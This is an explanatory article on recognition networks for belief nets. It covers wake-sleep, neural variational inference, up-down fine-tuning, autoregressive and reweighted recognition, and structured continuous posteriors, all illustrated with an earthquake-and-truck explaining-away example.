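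The first factor is larger when the sampled explanation is better. The second factor is the delta rule from the sleep phase, applied to the network's own samples instead of a fantasy. On average, the update follows the true gradient of the free energy, so it minimises the same divergence as mean field. Because the update needs no fantasies, the recognition network trains on the images it will have to explain.

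The baseline B(v) is a number that a second small network predicts from the image. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, because sⱼ − qⱼ averages zero, but it can remove much of the noise that made this gradient unattractive in 1995.

For example, suppose the house has jumped and both recognition probabilities are 0.5. Without a baseline, the first factor is −9.3 for a sample with one cause and −18.6 for a sample with both or neither, so the signal is negative even for good explanations, and the updates are large in both directions. A baseline of −14.0 changes these values to +4.65 and −4.65, which reduces the variance of the updates by a factor of ten.

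Mnih and Gregor reported that the method outperformed wake-sleep on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. In the earthquake and truck example, it would reduce the loss from 5.7 bits to 1 bit, as mean field does.

The recognition network uses the same weights for every image, so once it favours the earthquake as the explanation for one jump, it does so for every jump, and the generative model drifts towards a single cause for both events. Mean field with random starts avoids this problem. A lower free energy does not guarantee that the causes stay distinct.

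### Up-down fine-tuning

After a deep belief net has been trained layer by layer, the up-down algorithm unties the recognition weights from the generative weights and trains both sets with a modified form of wake-sleep.

1. In the upward pass, the recognition weights infer hidden states for a training image, and the downward weights learn from those states as in the wake phase. The top two layers, which form a restricted Boltzmann machine, learn by contrastive divergence.
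2. Starting from the states just inferred, the top two layers run a few rounds of Gibbs sampling.
3. In the downward pass, the network generates states for the lower layers from the result, and the recognition weights learn to recover them as in the sleep phase.

Hinton gives two reasons for starting the sleep phase near the data instead of with the usual independent sample from the model. The recognition weights then learn from states that resemble those of real images, and mode averaging becomes less of a problem.

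Suppose a recognition network always inferred "earthquake only" from a jump. An ordinary sleep phase would pull both probabilities back to 0.5. A downward pass that starts from the inferred state would mostly reproduce "earthquake only", so the network would keep inferring it. As with neural variational inference, training would then do little to move the network toward the explanation it misses.

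The restricted Boltzmann machine at the top also gives its layer a complementary prior, which offsets explaining away, unlike the independent prior of an ordinary Helmholtz machine.

Hinton tested the procedure on the 10,000 test images of MNIST.

| Stage of training | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 44,000 | 2.49% |
| After 300 passes of up-down training | 44,000 | 1.39% |
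| After 59 further passes | 60,000 | 1.25% |

Layer-by-layer training took a few hours, and the whole procedure took about a week. At the time, the best backpropagation networks built without special knowledge of images had an error rate of about 1.5%, and support vector machines, another standard classification method, had error rates of 1.0% to 1.1%.

Fine-tuning on the same images removed 110 of 249 errors, but it is unclear how much of this came from starting the downward pass near the data, because Hinton did not report a run that used ordinary wake-sleep for the same number of passes. He increased the rounds of Gibbs sampling from three to six and then to ten, and the validation error fell noticeably each time. Longer runs move the states further from the data, so staying as close as possible was evidently not essential, although they also improve learning in the top two layers.

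In the tests, classifying from a single random upward pass raised the error by about half a percentage point. Hinton removed this noise by passing probabilities upward instead of random states. Averaging over twenty random passes worked about equally well.

### A connection between rival causes

A recognition network can represent explaining away if its units choose their states in order and each unit receives the choices of those before it. The chain rule of probability shows that this is enough for any posterior:

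Q(h | v) = Q(h₁ | v) × Q(h₂ | v, h₁) × Q(h₃ | v, h₁, h₂) × …

A network of this kind is autoregressive. For the earthquake and the truck, it needs one extra connection, and the exact solution is

- P(earthquake on) = σ(−10.69 + 10.69 × jump)
- P(truck on) = σ(−10.69 + 20 × jump − 18.61 × earthquake)

Here "jump" and "earthquake" are 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. When the house jumps, the earthquake unit turns on with probability 0.5. The truck unit's log odds are then −9.31 if the earthquake unit is on and +9.31 if it is off, so the truck unit almost certainly takes the opposite state, which removes the whole 5.7-bit gap.

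The weight of −18.61 is the coupling between the two causes. One fixed weight is enough because the coupling in a sigmoid network does not depend on the observed unit's state. In a noisy-OR network the coupling does depend on that state, so the recognition unit would need a more flexible function, such as a small hidden layer of its own. A sigmoid network with three or more causes can also need a more flexible function, because the coupling between two causes then depends on what the data imply about the others.

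The sleep phase can train the extra connection without any change to its rule. Every fantasy includes the true states of all the causes, so the earthquake's state is just another input to the truck's recognition unit. Learning still uses only what Dayan and Hinton call the "purely local delta rule". The sleep phase still minimises the divergence in the wrong direction, but this no longer matters when the recognition distribution is exact, because both divergences are then zero.

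The same arrangement handles the earlier example, in which exactly one of ten causes is on. The first unit turns on with probability 1/10. If it stays off, the second turns on with probability 1/9, and so on until the tenth, which turns on if no other has. Once one unit is on, strong negative connections keep the later ones off. Nearly every sample then contains exactly one cause, compared with 39% of samples from independent units.

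The main drawback is speed, because connected units within a layer must be sampled one after another, whereas units in a factorial layer can all be sampled at once. A layer of n units also needs up to n(n − 1)/2 additional connections, or 4,950 for 100 units.

*Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (Habermann, Radev and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for finding the connections that a recognition network needs. Reversing the arrows of the generative model is wrong wherever two causes share an effect, because the reversed network treats the causes as independent once the effect is known. The paper's procedure, which builds on an algorithm by Stuhlmüller and colleagues, starts with the observed variables and adds the hidden ones in some order. Each new variable receives connections from the smallest set of earlier variables that, once known, makes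 the rest irrelevant to it.

In the house example, the earthquake unit receives a connection from the jump unit, and the truck unit receives connections from both. The reverse order of causes works equally well. In a densely connected layer, every pair of causes shares some pixels, so each unit generally needs a connection from every earlier unit in the layer.

### Reweighted samples

Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, draw several explanations of each image and give more weight to the better ones. For each of K samples from the recognition network, they calculate an importance weight,

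P(h, v) / Q(h | v)

and divide it by the sum of the weights for all K samples. The generative weights then learn from every sample in proportion to its normalised importance weight. With K = 1, this is the ordinary wake phase. The recognition weights can learn from the same weighted samples, which trains them on real images as well as, or instead of, fantasies.

The average of the unnormalised importance weights is also an unbiased estimate of the probability of the image. On average, its logarithm is a lower bound on the log probability, and this bound tightens as K increases.

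Suppose the recognition network has learned a probability of 0.5 for each of the earthquake and the truck. When the house jumps, a sample with exactly one cause has an importance weight about 11,000 times that of a sample with both or neither. If at least one of the K samples has exactly one cause, the samples with both or neither therefore have almost no effect. The chance that no sample has exactly one cause is 1 in 2ᴷ. The table shows the average change in the earthquake's generative weight per jump, in the same units as before, and the gap between the bound and the true log probability.

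| Samples | Chance that all are bad | Average weight change | Gap, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.242 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2498 | 0.10 |
| Exact posterior | – | 0.25 | 0 |

Each additional sample halves the error in learning, even though the recognition network still treats the causes as independent. Reweighting works here because mode averaging gives both good explanations substantial probability. If the network always sampled "earthquake only", all the samples would be identical and reweighting would change nothing. A recognition distribution that is too broad is therefore a better starting point than one concentrated on a single explanation.

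Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, measured this difference for models with continuous hidden variables. They trained a network on simulated data, which minimises the divergence in the same direction as the sleep phase, and compared it with a separate Gaussian fitted to each problem by minimising the free energy. They then reweighted samples from both. On problems with few observations or mixed types of observation, the network's samples gave lower errors in less total time, and fitting the Gaussians for longer did not reliably help. On problems with more data, the final errors were similar.

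Reweighting needs many samples when an image has many separate ambiguities. If ten pairs of causes each had to be resolved like the earthquake and the truck, independent units would resolve all ten correctly in only about one sample in a thousand, so a few samples would rarely include a good explanation. An autoregressive recognition network could resolve each pair as it sampled the units and would need far fewer samples.

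Bornschein and Bengio also argued that a layer of independent units is not powerful enough to approximate the posterior well. They reported substantially better generative models with a more powerful layer, the neural autoregressive distribution estimator (NADE), in which each unit receives information about earlier units through a small hidden layer.

### Keeping the dependence in continuous models

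Explaining away also occurs between continuous causes, usually as a negative correlation. For example, if two unknown quantities add up to a measured total, a higher value for one implies a lower value for the other. Much of the recent work on preserving this dependence concerns models with continuous causes.

Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, study networks in which each node is an unknown function of its parents, with a Gaussian process prior over each function. They compare a factorised approximation, which treats the functions at different nodes as independent in the posterior, with a structured one that allows dependence between nodes with a common child. They state that the factorised version cannot represent explaining away because it assumes that this dependence is absent.

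In their experiment, a partly observed child depends on the sum of two hidden parents. At a given input, samples from the structured approximation cover a wide range of values for the parents, with a negative correlation between the two. Samples from the factorised approximation have no such correlation and lie close to a single point, so one of many possible explanations appears nearly certain. The structured approximation also reconstructs the child more accurately.

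The improvement on real data was much smaller. Perlino and colleagues modelled measurements of 11 variables from a protein signalling network and measured the error of their probabilistic predictions with the average continuous ranked probability score.

| Measurements | Factorised: error | Structured: error | Factorised: minutes | Structured: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 902 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 11.9 | 15.9 |
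| 11,672 | 0.358 | 0.361 | 17.8 | 35.4 |

The structured version was slightly better on the smaller data set and slightly worse on the larger one. Many of the variables in this network are observed, which leaves less for the hidden causes to explain. Perlino and colleagues consider it an open question when the structured approximation improves predictions. Both versions need a new optimisation for each data set, so they are closer to mean field than to a recognition network.

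Ko and Domke's network takes as input the data and a description of a model, which lists the prior and the type of each observation. In a single pass of about 15 milliseconds, it outputs a Gaussian posterior that includes the dependence between every pair of hidden variables.

Some of the network's features describe single hidden variables and others describe pairs. Removing the pair features doubled the error in the posterior covariances, from 0.105 to 0.208, while the error in the means rose only from 0.053 to 0.073. The network also lets its representations of different observations influence one another before it combines them. Replacing this step with a simple sum raised the error in the means to 0.290. These comparisons somewhat overstate how much each part helps, because the reduced networks also had fewer weights.

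To guarantee a valid Gaussian, Ko and Domke restrict the network's output so that each diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This restriction can exclude the exact posterior when causes explain each other away. Suppose that D independent causes, each with a prior variance of 1, add up to one total, which is measured with noise of variance s². In the exact posterior's inverse covariance matrix, each diagonal entry is 1 + 1/s² and every other entry is 1/s², so the matrix satisfies the restriction only if s² is greater than D − 2.

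With 16 causes, the noise variance would have to exceed 14, although the variance of the total is only 16. The network cannot exactly represent the competition that a more precise measurement creates. This may be one reason why a conventional sampling method, given enough time, was more accurate than the reweighted network on Ko and Domke's problems with 16 hidden variables and a single observation. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so it could not represent two separate explanations like the earthquake and the truck.

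Habermann and colleagues instead use autoregressive recognition, and limit the computation by applying it only where needed. In one of their examples, 15 experts outlined skin lesions in 2,394 images, and the data measure how well pairs of experts agreed. Poor agreement could mean that the image was difficult or that one of the experts was unusual, so image effects and expert effects are competing explanations.

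Once the model's overall parameters and the expert effects are known, the data for one image give no further information about another. The network therefore infers the overall parameters first, then the expert effects one at a time, each given those before it, and finally all the images in parallel. It has to infer only 15 variables in sequence, instead of more than 2,400. The same trained weights also work for different numbers of experts and images.

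The results agreed well with those of Stan, a standard program for sampling from posteriors. The network drew 4,000 samples in about 2 seconds, while Stan took about 13 minutes to draw an equivalent number. Training took an hour and a half, so the network saves time after about seven analyses. In a larger example with more than 6,500 parameters, based on counts of robins across the United Kingdom, only the effects of the 31 survey years had to be sampled one after another.

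Habermann and colleagues, like Ko and Domke, train their networks entirely on simulations from user-specified models, which corresponds to a sleep phase without a wake phase. Their results show that one-pass or nearly one-pass inference can preserve much of the dependence between causes, but neither group tests whether better inference leads a generative model to learn more distinct features.
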